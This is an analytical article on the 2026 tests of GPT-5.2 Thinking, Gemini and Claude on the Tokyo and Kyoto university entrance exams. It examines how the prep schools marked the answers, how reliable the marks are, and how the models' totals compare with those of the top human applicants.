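Tokyo and Kyoto keep their marking rules private, so Kawaijuku's instructors almost certainly couldn't have marked the models by the same rules as the human applicants. Academic Jobs' *ChatGPT Outperforms Humans on UTokyo Entrance Exams* reports that the grading followed "standard rubrics used by universities", but this is almost certainly not literally true.

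The education ministry asks universities to publish the answers to their exams or, where no single answer is correct, the aims of the question or a sample answer. Tokyo and Kyoto publish their question papers, the points available in each subject, and statements of aims. The aims give a marker little help. For the U Thant question, they explain the kind of understanding the examiners wanted, but they don't list the facts an essay should include or the points for each. Tokyo also publishes statistics on the total scores of admitted applicants, but these don't show how examiners marked individual answers.

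Other universities publish more. Nagoya provides sample answers as well as aims. Sophia University's *2026年度一般選抜入学試験（TEAPスコア利用方式） 解答* (2026), the answer key for a Japanese history exam at a private university in Tokyo, gives the correct option for 14 of the 17 questions. The other three need written answers, for which the key refers readers to a separate sheet with sample answers, aims and marking points. With that sheet, an outsider could at least mark an answer as the university intended. Tokyo and Kyoto have released nothing as detailed for their 2026 essays.

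Academic Jobs gives no source for its claim about the rubrics, and it gets other facts about Japanese exams wrong. For example, it says the Common Test has included descriptive questions since 2021, although the government had abandoned that plan. Kyodo News, the Yomiuri, Japan Forward and Asia Business Daily say only that Kawaijuku's teachers or instructors did the marking. Readers can safely take Academic Jobs' phrase to mean, at most, that the instructors applied the standards they use for their own students.

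### What Kawaijuku has instead

Those standards come from long practice. Kawaijuku posts solutions to the Tokyo and Kyoto papers and runs mock exams that imitate them. For a mock exam, its staff have to write a complete mark scheme that sets out the elements of a good answer, the points for each, and how to treat an unexpected but valid approach. Markers then apply the scheme to large numbers of handwritten scripts and soon find where it is unclear.

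The school also surveys Common Test candidates on their performance. Hasegawa, one of its mathematics instructors, used the results in *大学入試 分析と対策* (2025), an analysis of the 2025 university entrance exams. Candidates averaged 7.1 points out of 10 on a question about numbers and expressions, and 6.1 out of 15 on one about quadratic functions. Such figures give an instructor a good sense of what strong and weak candidates can do.

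Prep schools have to estimate how many points each question on the second-stage exams carries. The University of Tokyo tells applicants their own marks in each subject, and prep schools ask former candidates to write out their exam answers again from memory. Comparing these answers with the marks gives a school some idea of how strict the university's examiners are. But a mark for a whole subject doesn't show which sentences earned the points, and candidates don't remember their answers perfectly.

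Kawaijuku's marks are therefore informed estimates of what the university would have given. They could be too high or too low, possibly in the same direction across a whole subject. For instance, if Kawaijuku's history mark scheme is more generous than the University of Tokyo's, all three models benefited from it, but the human applicants they were compared with did not. Toshin also had to write its own mark scheme.

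An earlier Japanese project avoided this problem by using a mock exam. The National Institute of Informatics (2016) reported in a press release that the AI system from its project "Can a Robot Get into the University of Tokyo?" took a written mock of the Tokyo exam in world history and mathematics. Yoyogi Seminar, another prep-school chain, had set the mock for human candidates. It could mark their answers and the AI's by the same scheme, so the project could compare the scores directly. LifePrompt used the real exam, which makes its result more interesting, but the universities' examiners marked the human candidates' answers and Kawaijuku marked the AI's.

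### The marks by subject

The table shows the second-stage subject results that Kyodo News and Asia Business Daily reported.

| Second-stage subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (two papers at each university) | 100% on all four | 100% on three | not reported |
| Chemistry, Kyoto | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Physics, Tokyo | over 90% | not reported | 100% |
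| Chemistry, Tokyo | over 90% | not reported | not reported |
| English, Tokyo | about 90% | not reported | not reported |
| World history, Tokyo | 25% | 80% | not reported |
| Japanese history, Tokyo | not reported | 70% | highest of the three |

(The table assumes that the reported physics and chemistry results for GPT-5.2 Thinking apply to Tokyo.)

There is no published figure for Japanese, but the science total gives a rough one. The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, a broadcast discussion of the results, gives that total as 503.59. If the second-stage marks add up to a whole number, the 0.59 must come from the Common Test. Tokyo scales the Common Test from 1,000 points to 110, so each original point is worth 0.11. Only a Common Test score ending in 69 would produce the 0.59, and 969 is the only such score close to the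 model's reported average of 97 percent. A score of 969 converts to 106.59, which leaves 397 out of 440 for the second stage.

The model earned 120 of those 397 points in mathematics and about 108 in English, which leaves about 169 for Japanese, physics and chemistry. If it earned more than 90 percent in the two sciences, or at least 108 of 120 points, its Japanese score was at most about 61 out of 80, or 76 percent. This fits Asia Business Daily's statement that the model struggled with Japanese and history.

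The mathematics marks are the most impressive because the year's problems were widely considered difficult, according to Japan Forward. Full marks also mean that the instructors found no reason to deduct points from any of the arguments. Some of them had marked ChatGPT's answers in 2025, when it scored 38 out of 120 on the science paper. Its explanations that year contained mistakes and left out steps. This time they praised its reasoning on that paper as extremely sophisticated and much closer to a model answer.

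A university examiner might have taken off a point or two for a step that Kawaijuku's instructors accepted. But the main evidence for the score is the proofs themselves, which markers can check line by line, and a wrong proof on a hard question rarely looks right to several experienced teachers. If LifePrompt published the answers, any mathematician could confirm the score.

### The 25 percent in world history

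The reports differ on what the lowest score covers. Kyodo News wrote that ChatGPT scored only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects like world history. Asia Business Daily, citing Nikkei, gives 25 percent as the score for the whole Tokyo world history exam. The difference matters because Tokyo's world history papers usually include short factual questions too, so a candidate with poor essays can still get a reasonable mark.

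The model cannot have done as badly in Japanese history as in world history if both papers counted toward its humanities total of 452, although Kyodo's wording suggests that it did. The Common Test contributed about 107 points, mathematics 80 and English about 108. That leaves about 157 for Japanese, which is worth 120 points, and the two history papers, presumably worth 60 each. If the model had scored 25 percent on both history papers, it would have earned 30 points from them and needed about 127 out of 120 in Japanese.

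Nikkei's version is more likely to be right. The newspaper took part in the study, so it probably saw the marks, and it reported Gemini's 80 percent the same way, as a score for the subject. If so, GPT-5.2 Thinking earned about 15 of the 60 points in world history.

Some doubt remains because the model would also have needed about 142 of the 180 points (79 percent) in Japanese and Japanese history, which is rather high for subjects that Nikkei described as weak. The numbers would be more plausible if the 25 percent covered only the world history essays, or if LifePrompt had counted geography towards the total instead of world history. A list of marks by subject would settle the question.

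Both versions suggest that the essays caused the low score. A model that scored at least 90 percent on the multiple-choice exam in January should be able to answer short factual questions about world history. If 15 points was its score for the whole paper, it probably earned many of those points on the short questions and very few on the essays.

Asia Business Daily reports that the instructors found the model had "knowledge but weak logical connections". The answer that lists facts about Caesar without explaining the murder has the same weakness. According to the broadcast discussion, ChatGPT also had trouble choosing and organising information, constructing sentences, and understanding what the history questions required. The discussion doesn't attribute these comments to the markers, but if they are accurate, the model lost some points by answering a slightly different question from the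 one on the paper.

The size of the deductions for over-long answers could also greatly affect how to interpret the main essay's 25 percent score. Some Japanese markers give an over-long answer no points because a candidate couldn't have fitted it on the sheet. If the instructors did this with the main essay, the score would partly measure how well the model counts characters, whereas if they took off only a point or two, it would reflect the quality of the history.

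Gemini scored 80 percent, or about 48 points, so an AI model could do well on these questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned 15 points, presumably from the same instructors using the same scheme. A strict scheme or a general dislike of AI prose would have lowered both scores. Nikkei suggested that the models' different strengths reflect their training data and characteristics. That is plausible, but each model probably wrote only one set of essays, and one long essay can account for a large share of the marks. GPT-5.2 Thinking may have misjudged a question it would have handled better on another attempt.

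### How far the marks can be trusted

In a 2026 slide deck on assessment, Yoshida, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, says a good test is valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning its results are stable and consistent. For written answers, reliability depends largely on whether another marker would give the same score.

The public accounts don't include how many instructors read each answer or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell whether the 25 percent was one instructor's opinion or the agreed view of several. The usual safeguard is to have two people mark each answer separately and a third decide when their marks are far apart. The size of the gaps between marks would also help readers judge how much weight to put on a score.

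Research on school exams suggests that the risk is much greater in history than in mathematics. English exam boards give ordinary markers some answers that senior examiners have already marked, without telling them which ones. In *Marking consistency metrics – An update* (2018), England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used the differences between the marks to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the grade the senior examiners would have given. It was about 96 percent in mathematics, 56 percent in history, and 52 percent in English language and literature.

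Those figures make history marking seem less reliable than it is, because a difference of one or two points can change the grade of a candidate close to a boundary. They aren't evidence that two trained markers would often disagree by 33 points out of 60, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 Thinking in world history. A disagreement of 5 or 6 points on an essay paper would be much less surprising. A difference of that size is small compared with the model's 50-point lead over the top Science III applicant, but a substantial part of its 18-point lead in the humanities.

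Mathematics marking can be inconsistent too. In *Reliability of Grading Work in Mathematics* (1913), Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same geometry paper to American high schools, where more than 100 teachers graded it. The marks ranged from 28 to above 90 out of 100. The teachers had no shared mark scheme, so they disagreed about how much to deduct for faults such as a missing step or an untidy page. Kawaijuku's instructors presumably had a shared scheme, which should have made their marks much more consistent. Markers also agree more easily on full marks than on partial credit, because they don't have to decide how much to deduct for a mistake.

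The instructors almost certainly knew that they were marking AI answers. Kawaijuku was a partner in the study, and the instructors compared the 2026 answers with the ones ChatGPT had written the year before. None of the reports mentions human answers being mixed in. Typed answers would also have revealed this, since candidates write by hand.

Markers seem to give AI-written text good grades when they don't know its source. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe, Kelly Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 to online psychology exams at a British university under the names of invented students. The markers weren't told, and they missed 94 percent of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions received grades half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

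Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text can change how people judge it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Tiffany Zhu, Iain Weissburg and colleagues asked people to compare passages written by humans and by language models. The raters couldn't tell unlabelled passages apart, but when the passages had labels, they preferred those labelled as human by more than 30 percent, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. The raters weren't teachers working from a mark scheme, so the effect on exam marks may be much smaller. If Kawaijuku's instructors had a similar bias, the models' essay scores would be too low.

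The instructors may also have been biased in the other direction. They knew that the results would appear in a national newspaper, and a marker who expects a strong answer may fill in a missing step without noticing. Kawaijuku could have tested for both effects by typing up some of its best students' answers, mixing them with the models' answers, and having instructors mark them all without knowing which were which. This would also have provided human scores on the same mark scheme, which the published comparison lacks.

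## Adding up the totals and comparing them with the top human scores

LifePrompt combined the model's January and February points into totals on the universities' own scales. Kyodo News published four of these totals, two for each university, and GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the top passing score in all four comparisons, by 18 to 78 points. These leads are hard to compare directly because the scales have different maximums. A modest marking error could erase the 18-point lead.

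### How each university calculates a total

Every stream at Tokyo uses the same formula, which the University of Tokyo sets out in its guidelines for applicants:

total = (Common Test points × 110 ÷ 1,000) + second-stage points

A candidate with 900 points on the Common Test and 300 on the second-stage papers would score 99 + 300 = 399 out of 550. This formula comes from the 2025 guidelines, but the news reports give the same maximum for 2026. AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* (2026) also reports that the university didn't change its scoring.

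Humanities and science candidates count different papers towards their 1,000 Common Test points. Humanities candidates take two subjects from geography, history and civics and a basic science paper, while science candidates take one of those subjects and two full science papers. GPT-5.2 Thinking may therefore have had slightly different Common Test scores for its two Tokyo totals, but a difference of 10 points out of 1,000 would change a total by only 1.1 points. Tokyo also reweights the English exam, giving reading 140 points and listening 60 instead of the original 100 each.

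In Kyoto's Faculty of Law, the Common Test counts for 285 of the 885 points. For Medicine, Kyoto University converts Common Test scores subject by subject, according to its 2026 guidelines. Japanese, mathematics, science, the foreign language, and the combined field of geography, history and civics are worth 50 points each, and informatics is worth 25, for a total of 275. The second-stage papers are worth 1,000 points: 300 for science, 300 for the foreign language, 250 for mathematics and 150 for Japanese. This brings the maximum for Medicine to 1,275.

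### The four leads

| Competition | Maximum | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Top passing score | Lead | Lead as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 550 | 503 | 453 (Science III) | 50 | 9.1% |
| Tokyo, humanities | 550 | 452 | 434 (Humanities III) | 18 | 3.3% |
| Kyoto, Law | 885 | 771 | 734 | 37 | 4.2% |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,275 | 1,176 | 1,098 | 78 | 6.1% |

The human scores for Kyoto match the university's figures. Kyoto University's *Guide Book 2027* gives the highest 2026 totals as 734.91 in Law and 1,098.25 in medicine. The medical figure is for the department that trains doctors. The faculty's other department, human health sciences, has a separate competition and a different maximum. Kyodo evidently dropped the decimals instead of rounding, since 734.91 would round to 735. It did the same with the model's science total of 503.59, so any of the leads could be off by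 up to a point.

Japan Forward attributes Tokyo's top passing scores to the university's announcement, and Asia News Network gives the same numbers. AcademicJobs reports a top score of 453.60 for Science III and says it was the highest in any stream. Its article is careless in places. It gives two figures for the fall in Science I's lowest passing score, 17.6 points and 9.76 points, and only the larger one fits the 2025 score that the University of Tokyo published. But its Science III figure agrees with the newspapers'.

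The top scorers were far ahead of most people who got in. In Kyoto Law, the average successful applicant had 601.63 points and the lowest had 558.08. The model's 771 was about 169 points above the average, but only 37 above the best applicant. In medicine, the average was 940.75 and the lowest was 876.62. If the markers were much too generous, the model would still have had enough points for a place, but it might not have beaten every other applicant.

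### Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 on the Tokyo science exam, 43 points above the top Science III applicant, according to Asia Business Daily. Although most headlines were about ChatGPT, Gemini also had the best humanities total, ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The article doesn't give that total, but it must be at least 452, which is higher than the top humanities applicant's score.

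The 7-point gap between the two models in science is too small to show which is better, even though the same instructors presumably marked both.

Asia Business Daily reports only that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the pass marks in every stream and faculty, including Science III and Kyoto medicine, and gives no totals. Some outlets turned this into a much stronger claim. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) states that all three models beat every human applicant at both universities, but later says that Claude exceeded "passing thresholds".

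AcademicJobs puts the lowest passing score in Science III at about 346, more than 100 points below the highest. The gap in Kyoto medicine is about 222 points. Claude could have scored anywhere in those ranges, or above them. Nikkei's comment that all the models performed at the level of top Tokyo candidates may have caused the confusion, but a top candidate isn't necessarily the highest scorer. None of the reports gives Gemini's Kyoto totals, so Gizchina's claim is also unsupported for Gemini there.

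### How much of each total depends on the markers

None of the reports splits the model's totals into Common Test and second-stage points, but the split can be estimated from its Common Test score of about 97 percent. The Common Test counts for 110 points at Tokyo, so the model would have earned about 106.7 of them. That leaves about 345 of the 440 second-stage points in the humanities and about 396 in science, close to the 397 inferred from the decimals in the science total.

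The same method works for Kyoto. In Law, 97 percent of 285 is about 276, which leaves 495 of 600 points for the second stage. In Medicine, 97 percent of 275 is about 267, which leaves 909 of 1,000. If the Common Test score was 96 or 98 percent instead, the second-stage estimates would change by only about 1 point at Tokyo and 3 at Kyoto.

Most of the model's lead in science must have come from the second-stage answers, which Kawaijuku marked. The universities don't publish the top scorers' Common Test results, but Tokyo publishes the average for everyone it allows to sit the second stage. In Science III in 2025, that average was 901 out of 1,000, or 99 points after scaling. If the top scorer in 2026 did no better than that, about 8 points of the model's lead came from the Common Test and the other 42 from the second-stage papers. The top scorer probably beat that average, which would make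 the Common Test's share of the lead smaller.

The Common Test may have mattered more in the humanities. The 2025 average for Humanities III was 859, or about 94.5 points after scaling. If the top scorer had that average, 12 points of the model's 18-point lead would have come from the Common Test, which is held in January and marked with an answer key, but only about 2 would have if the top scorer had 950.

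### How large a marking error would erase each lead

The table shows how much the markers would have to have overmarked the model's papers, on average, for its true score to equal the top applicant's. It leaves out mathematics, where the model got full marks and a large marking error is least likely. The second-stage figures are estimates.

| Competition | Second-stage points | Points outside mathematics | Lead | Over-marking that would erase it |
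|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 396 of 440 | 276 of 320 | 50 | 16 percentage points |
| Tokyo, humanities | 345 of 440 | 265 of 360 | 18 | 5 percentage points |
| Kyoto, Law | 495 of 600 | 345 of 450 | 37 | 8 percentage points |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 909 of 1,000 | 659 of 750 | 78 | 10 percentage points |

In Tokyo's humanities exam, Japanese, English, and the two history or geography subjects combined are each worth 120 points. If markers gave ChatGPT six points too many in each, correcting the error would erase its lead. Markers could easily differ by that much on essays and translations. In the science exam, they would have had to give about 19 points too many in English, 19 in the science subjects and 12 in Japanese. That is hard to believe, especially as physics and chemistry answers often end in a number or formula that is either right or wrong.

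It also matters whether the errors were random or all went in the same direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical error was 5 points in each of Japanese, English and the two history papers, and that the errors were independent. Some would cancel out, and the typical error in the sum would be √4 × 5 = 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance of one large enough to explain the whole 18-point lead would be about 4 percent. In science, the lead would be five times the typical error, so random error could hardly explain it.

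But if Kawaijuku's mark schemes were 5 points too generous in each of the four subjects, the model would have gained 20 extra points, and its true humanities total would be below the top applicant's. Having several instructors mark each answer wouldn't correct this, because they would all be using the same schemes. The university's examiners could equally have been more generous than Kawaijuku, in which case the model's real lead would be larger than 18 points.

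The English listening questions add another uncertainty. The university doesn't publish how many points they are worth, but if their share of the marks matches their share of the exam time, they account for about 30 of the 120 points. A model that answered them from a transcript could have gained more points on them than its humanities lead.

Nikkei also reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the top scores in every faculty at Kyoto, although Kyodo gave totals for only two faculties. Letters probably had one of the narrowest margins. Its best applicant earned 638.46 out of 750, or 85 percent, compared with 83 percent for the best applicant in Law. Letters also gives less weight to mathematics, the model's strongest subject.

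Law and Letters test the same four subjects, so the model's Law total can be used to roughly estimate its Letters total. In Law, it scored about 345 points in Japanese, English, and history or geography. Letters counts English out of 150 instead of 200, which would remove about 45 points if the model scored 90 percent in English, as it did at Tokyo, leaving about 300. Adding 100 for mathematics and about 242 for the Common Test gives 642, less than 4 points above the top human score. Nikkei's claim is consistent with this estimate, but the score on one essay could have changed the outcome.

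### The choice of history and geography subjects

Tokyo's humanities candidates have to choose their two history or geography subjects when they apply, about three weeks before the exam and usually after years of study. LifePrompt could have had the models answer all three papers and then chosen which two to count.

Some evidence suggests that the models took geography. Asia Business Daily refers to 11 subjects set by the two universities "respectively", which seems to mean 11 at each. Japanese and mathematics have separate humanities and science papers, which makes four, and English makes five. Japanese history, world history, physics and chemistry bring the total to nine. Geography and biology are the most likely candidates for the other two.

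The choice of subjects could easily change the total by more than the 18-point lead. If GPT-5.2 Thinking's total of 452 includes its roughly 15 points in world history, LifePrompt probably didn't choose the best pair. Using a geography score of 70 percent instead, for instance, would have raised the total by 27 points to 479.

If the 452-point total includes Japanese history and geography, the lead is much less secure. An applicant who had chosen world history would have to count that paper, however badly it went. If the model earned more than 33 points in either of the other two subjects, replacing that score with its 15 points in world history would have put its total below 434.

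Kyoto Law has the same problem on a larger scale because candidates take only one history or geography subject, worth 100 points. A candidate with 80 percent in one subject and 25 percent in another would gain 55 points by choosing the better one, which is more than the model's 37-point lead. None of the reports gives the model's history or geography marks at Kyoto or specifies which subject counted.

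The choice of subjects matters less in Tokyo's science streams. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored over 90 percent in both physics and chemistry, so perfect scores in two other subjects would have added at most about 12 points.

### What a top passing score represents

A top passing score is one person's result on one year's exam, and it changes from year to year. The table shows Tokyo's highest totals. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the university's release. The 2026 figures come from the news coverage, which gives only the highest score in each group of streams.

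| Stream | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 441.62 | 438.54 | not reported |
| Humanities II | 432.66 | 418.42 | not reported |
| Humanities III | 426.16 | 420.03 | 434 |
| Science I | 446.68 | 444.05 | not reported |
| Science II | 431.30 | 423.86 | not reported |
| Science III | 464.19 | 473.06 | 453.60 |

The top score in Science III fell by about 19 points between 2025 and 2026. Against the 2025 top score, the model's lead would have been 30 points instead of 50. In the humanities, its lead would have been about 13 points over the best applicant of 2025 and 10 over the best of 2024. The model's 2026 totals are higher than any top passing score from 2024 to 2026, but the 2024 and 2025 scores come from different exams.

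The 2026 exam was probably harder for human applicants. The lowest passing score fell from 321.00 to 303.39 in Science I and from 368.67 to about 346 in Science III, according to AcademicJobs. A mathematics paper as hard as the 2026 one can widen the gap between a model that solves every problem and an applicant who runs out of time on the last one.

Mathematics was decisive in science. If GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 38 out of 120 in mathematics, as ChatGPT did in 2025, with its other scores unchanged, its total would have been 421. That would still have been enough for Science III, but 32 points below the best applicant's total.

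Comparing the model with a top scorer also favours the human side in one way. Tokyo had more than 1,200 humanities places in 2025, and the highest total among so many people usually reflects some luck as well as ability. The best applicant may have had a good day, or prepared a topic that happened to come up. On another exam of the same difficulty, that applicant would probably score a little lower. The model presumably had only one attempt, so its score wasn't selected as the highest of many.

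The published maximum covers only applicants who were admitted. This makes little difference in most faculties, where points decide admission and the highest scorer nearly always gets a place. In medicine, an applicant with an excellent total can still fail the interview. A rejected applicant could therefore have scored higher than the published maximum, although this is unlikely, so "every successful applicant" is more accurate than "every applicant".

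Neither university adds interview points to the total, so the lack of an interview doesn't affect the model's 503 or 1,176. But both can reject an applicant because of the interview, whatever their exam score. At Tokyo, several staff members interview each Science III applicant individually, and may call some back for another interview. They assess motivation, logic, ethics and communication. Kyoto assesses whether applicants are suited to being doctors or medical researchers, and asks them to write about why they applied.

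The applicants also earned their totals under time limits. Tokyo allows 520 minutes for the second-stage papers, spread over two days, and Kyoto allows medical applicants 540. Science applicants at Tokyo have 150 minutes for two science subjects, so they have to choose which questions to skip. The models work much faster and don't get tired, so they had less need to choose between checking one answer and starting another. Those are real advantages, but because of them a higher total doesn't show that a model understands the subjects better than an applicant.

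The universities also don't publish the top scorers' marks by subject. The best humanities applicant may have written much better history essays than GPT-5.2 Thinking but lost that advantage in mathematics. The total doesn't show this, because an applicant with 80 percent in every subject can have the same total as one with full marks in mathematics and 25 percent in world history.

### What Kurihara and Endo made of the result

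Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio professor who objects to AI and people competing on the same field, compared the result to a calculator doing sums faster and more accurately than a person. He told Kyodo News that it was "only natural for AI to earn high scores". He thinks that people are still better at creating new value, and that universities should rethink exams that test memory and calculation.

He has a good point about the competition. Universities use the total to choose among applicants with broadly similar schooling, and to predict who will do well in their courses. A model has been prepared very differently and won't attend the university, so its rank among the applicants doesn't mean what a person's would.

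The comparison with a calculator fits the results less well. If the exams mainly rewarded memory, world history should have been one of the model's best subjects, but it was its worst. The model earned full marks in mathematics for written arguments, which a calculator can't produce. The University of Tokyo also states in its guidelines that it values connecting knowledge more than cramming it.

A perfect score wouldn't refute Kurihara's claim about creating new value, and the low history score doesn't support it, because the examiners already know how to answer the questions they set and give no credit for discovering something new.

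Endo took the result as a sign of how fast AI is improving and a reason for companies to plan 10 to 20 years ahead. Tokyo Weekender presented him and Kurihara as experts, although Endo runs the company that carried out the test.

A LifePrompt official made a similar argument in the Yomiuri, calling the speed of AI's progress astounding. The English version of the article quotes the official as saying that ChatGPT hadn't come close to passing "last year", which must be a mistake, since the failure was in 2024. Gizchina wrongly reported that Endo had said AI couldn't process Japanese well enough to write essays. His remark was about the multiple-choice Common Test in January, before the models had written any essays.

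The improvement is real, and in science it is too large to be explained by uncertainty about the marking. The scores are much weaker evidence that a model will be useful in business. An exam question contains nearly everything a candidate needs, has a known answer and takes minutes or hours. Office work often depends on information that nobody has written down, and it may take months to learn whether a decision was right. A company deciding whether to use a model for its contracts or customer service would learn more by testing it on last year's cases than from its total on the Tokyo exam.

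## Earlier rounds and a rival prep school's test of the same exam

A high score in a single year could come from an easy paper or lenient markers as well as from a good model. LifePrompt tested earlier versions of ChatGPT on the Tokyo exam in 2024 and 2025, so its results can be compared over time. In 2026, the prep-school chain Toshin also gave the Tokyo papers to three models and had its own staff mark the answers.

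### LifePrompt's rounds from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 LifePrompt tested GPT-4, which scored below the lowest passing score, according to Kyodo News. In 2025 the company tested o1, which passed. o1 was OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, as GPT-5.2 Thinking does.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the Tokyo exam | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Common Test, subjects typical of Humanities I | 66% | 91% | 97% |
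| Tokyo science mathematics, out of 120 | not reported | 38 | 120 |
| Result at Tokyo | failed every stream | passed | beat the top passing scores |

GPT-4 might not have reached the second stage. Its 66 percent is worth 594 points on the 2024 Common Test, which was out of 900 because the exam did not include informatics until 2025. In Humanities III, the lowest score among candidates allowed to sit the second-stage exam in 2024 was 623, according to the University of Tokyo. Humanities I and II had no such cutoff that year, so GPT-4 could have sat the second-stage exam there. The lowest passing total in Humanities I was 331 out of 550. The Common Test would have contributed about 73 points to GPT-4's total, so GPT-4 must have earned less than 59 percent of the second-stage points. Its real second-stage score may have been much lower.

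By 2025, the Common Test was no longer an obstacle. o1 scored 91 percent, above the 86 percent average among candidates who reached the second stage in Humanities I. After scaling, that was worth about 100 points. The lowest passing totals in the three humanities streams ranged from 322 to 336, so o1 needed 50 to 54 percent of the second-stage points to pass, depending on the stream.

The same arithmetic shows how o1 could have passed in science despite scoring 38 out of 120 in mathematics. If its Common Test score was about the same with science subjects, it needed 55 percent of the other 320 second-stage points to get into Science II, and 72 percent to get into Science III. A model that did well in English, physics and chemistry could have reached either figure. Kyodo News didn't specify which streams o1 passed.

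In slides from October 2025, Endo summed up the tests by announcing an age in which anyone can cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo standard. At the time, the claim rested on a pass by a model that had earned less than a third of the marks in science mathematics. A pass takes only about 60 percent of the points in most streams.

Because a Common Test score can't go above 100 percent, the share of points lost is a better guide to progress than the gain in score. That share fell from 34 percent to 9 and then to 3, so each new model removed at least two-thirds of the remaining losses, even though the score seemed to level off, rising 25 percentage points and then 6. The last gain added less than 7 points on Tokyo's 550-point scale, though, while the improvement in science mathematics added 82.

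Some of those 82 points probably came from better written explanations. The 2025 explanations had mistakes and gaps, so o1 may have reached some correct results without earning full credit for them. LifePrompt could separate better explanations from better problem-solving by publishing how many final answers were right each year. Toshin also judged the 2026 science mathematics paper to be harder than before, so an easier paper can't explain the rise.

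### What stayed the same and what changed

In each round, LifePrompt gave a recent OpenAI model a new set of papers, so no model could have gained by memorising the questions an earlier model had answered. According to Endo's slides, the rounds took place in January and March of 2024 and 2025, soon after people sat the exams.

According to Asia Business Daily, some of the Kawaijuku instructors who marked the 2026 answers had also marked the 2025 ones. This overlap makes it less likely that a change in strictness produced the improvement, but doesn't rule it out, because a new paper needs a new mark scheme and the instructors knew which year's answers they were reading. Still, no plausible change in strictness would explain a rise from 38 points to 120.

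The comparison between 2024 and 2025 is weaker. None of the reports identifies who marked GPT-4's answers or describes how LifePrompt entered the questions in either year. If it typed them in 2024 and used images in 2025, as it did in 2026, the tasks were somewhat different. It is also unclear whether LifePrompt blocked web search in those years. Kyodo News mentioned the block on search sites just after noting that the tests had begun in 2024, but the sentence seems to describe only the 2026 Common Test.

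LifePrompt added Kyoto's exam in 2026. Endo's slides list only the Common Test and the Tokyo exam for earlier years, so there are no earlier Kyoto scores to compare with the 771 in Law or the 1,176 in Medicine. The extra university may help explain why the company announced its results as late as 27 April, since Kawaijuku's instructors had to mark three models' answers to two universities' papers.

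### The remark about last year's result

The 2025 pass conflicts with the LifePrompt official's remark, in the Yomiuri article carried by Asia News Network, that ChatGPT had fallen far short "last year". But the official also said that ChatGPT took only two years to reach the top score, which points to GPT-4's failure in 2024. Japan Forward also reports that it failed in every stream in 2024. Most likely, the official meant the year before last and the error was introduced in the interview, the writing or the translation into English.

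The mistake is easy to believe because the Yomiuri article reports the 38 points in mathematics just before the quotation. A reader could conclude from such a low mark that the 2025 model had failed the whole exam.

### Toshin's test on the exam days

Nagase, the company that runs the Toshin schools, published its results on 3 March 2026, almost eight weeks before LifePrompt. Toshin ran the models on 25 and 26 February, immediately after the exams ended, because questions and solutions spread online over time. LifePrompt reportedly blocked search sites to guard against this. Toshin relied on speed instead and didn't mention a search setting in its release.

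Toshin says the models had no "prior learning". Since the models had already been trained, this presumably means that the staff gave them no past papers, sample answers or other preparation before the questions.

The staff converted each question's wording to text and supplied figures and tables as images. The models did not receive the answer sheet, so when a question had no stated character limit, the staff allowed 30 characters for each line on the sheet.

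Toshin's teaching department wrote model answers, assigned points and set marking criteria on the day of each exam, and gave partial credit. Markers who have had their criteria for only a few hours are less likely to have decided how to grade an unusual but valid solution.

Toshin chose Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It left out DeepSeek, a Chinese model, because the latest version dated from December 2025 and DeepSeek had scored poorly in a preliminary study that year. GPT-5.2 also came out in December 2025, so the poor scores were presumably the deciding reason. Toshin therefore tested only models it expected to do well, and a broader selection would probably have had a lower average.

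Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all scored at least 80 percent in both humanities and science, and they ranked in that order in both. Claude's best total was close to 90 percent. All three earned full marks in humanities mathematics.

Toshin compared these scores with the lowest passing total, which it put at about 60 percent of the combined points in a normal year. The comparison is rough, since its models sat only the second-stage exam, but the conclusion is safe. Eighty percent of 440 is 352 points. With nothing at all from the Common Test, that would have exceeded the lowest passing total in every stream in 2025 except Science III, where it was 369. In 2026, it would have exceeded the reported Science III figure of about 346 as well. (A real applicant with no Common Test points could not have sat the second stage.)

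Toshin also timed the models, while LifePrompt's published results don't include times. The models took one or two minutes for Japanese history or world history and less than 20 minutes for mathematics. At a similar speed, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have finished LifePrompt's test well within the time limits.

Nagase has a commercial interest in the subject too. Much of its press release promotes its AI practice courses and a system that helps teachers correct essays. A strong result makes those products look more credible, although the company also reported the models' failures on figures and historical sources.

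### How the two protocols compare

| | LifePrompt, 2026 | Toshin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Common Test, Tokyo and Kyoto second stage | Tokyo second stage |
| Models | GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Date of the second-stage run | not reported | 25 and 26 February |
| Results published | 27 April | 3 March |
| Form of the questions | images | typed text, with figures as images |
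| Length limits | method not reported; markers deducted points for some over-long answers | 30 characters for each line on the answer sheet |
| Protection against online solutions | search sites blocked in January; February setting not reported | run immediately after the exams |
| Mark scheme | Kawaijuku's | Toshin's, written the same day |
| Human comparison | top passing scores | usual lowest passing score |

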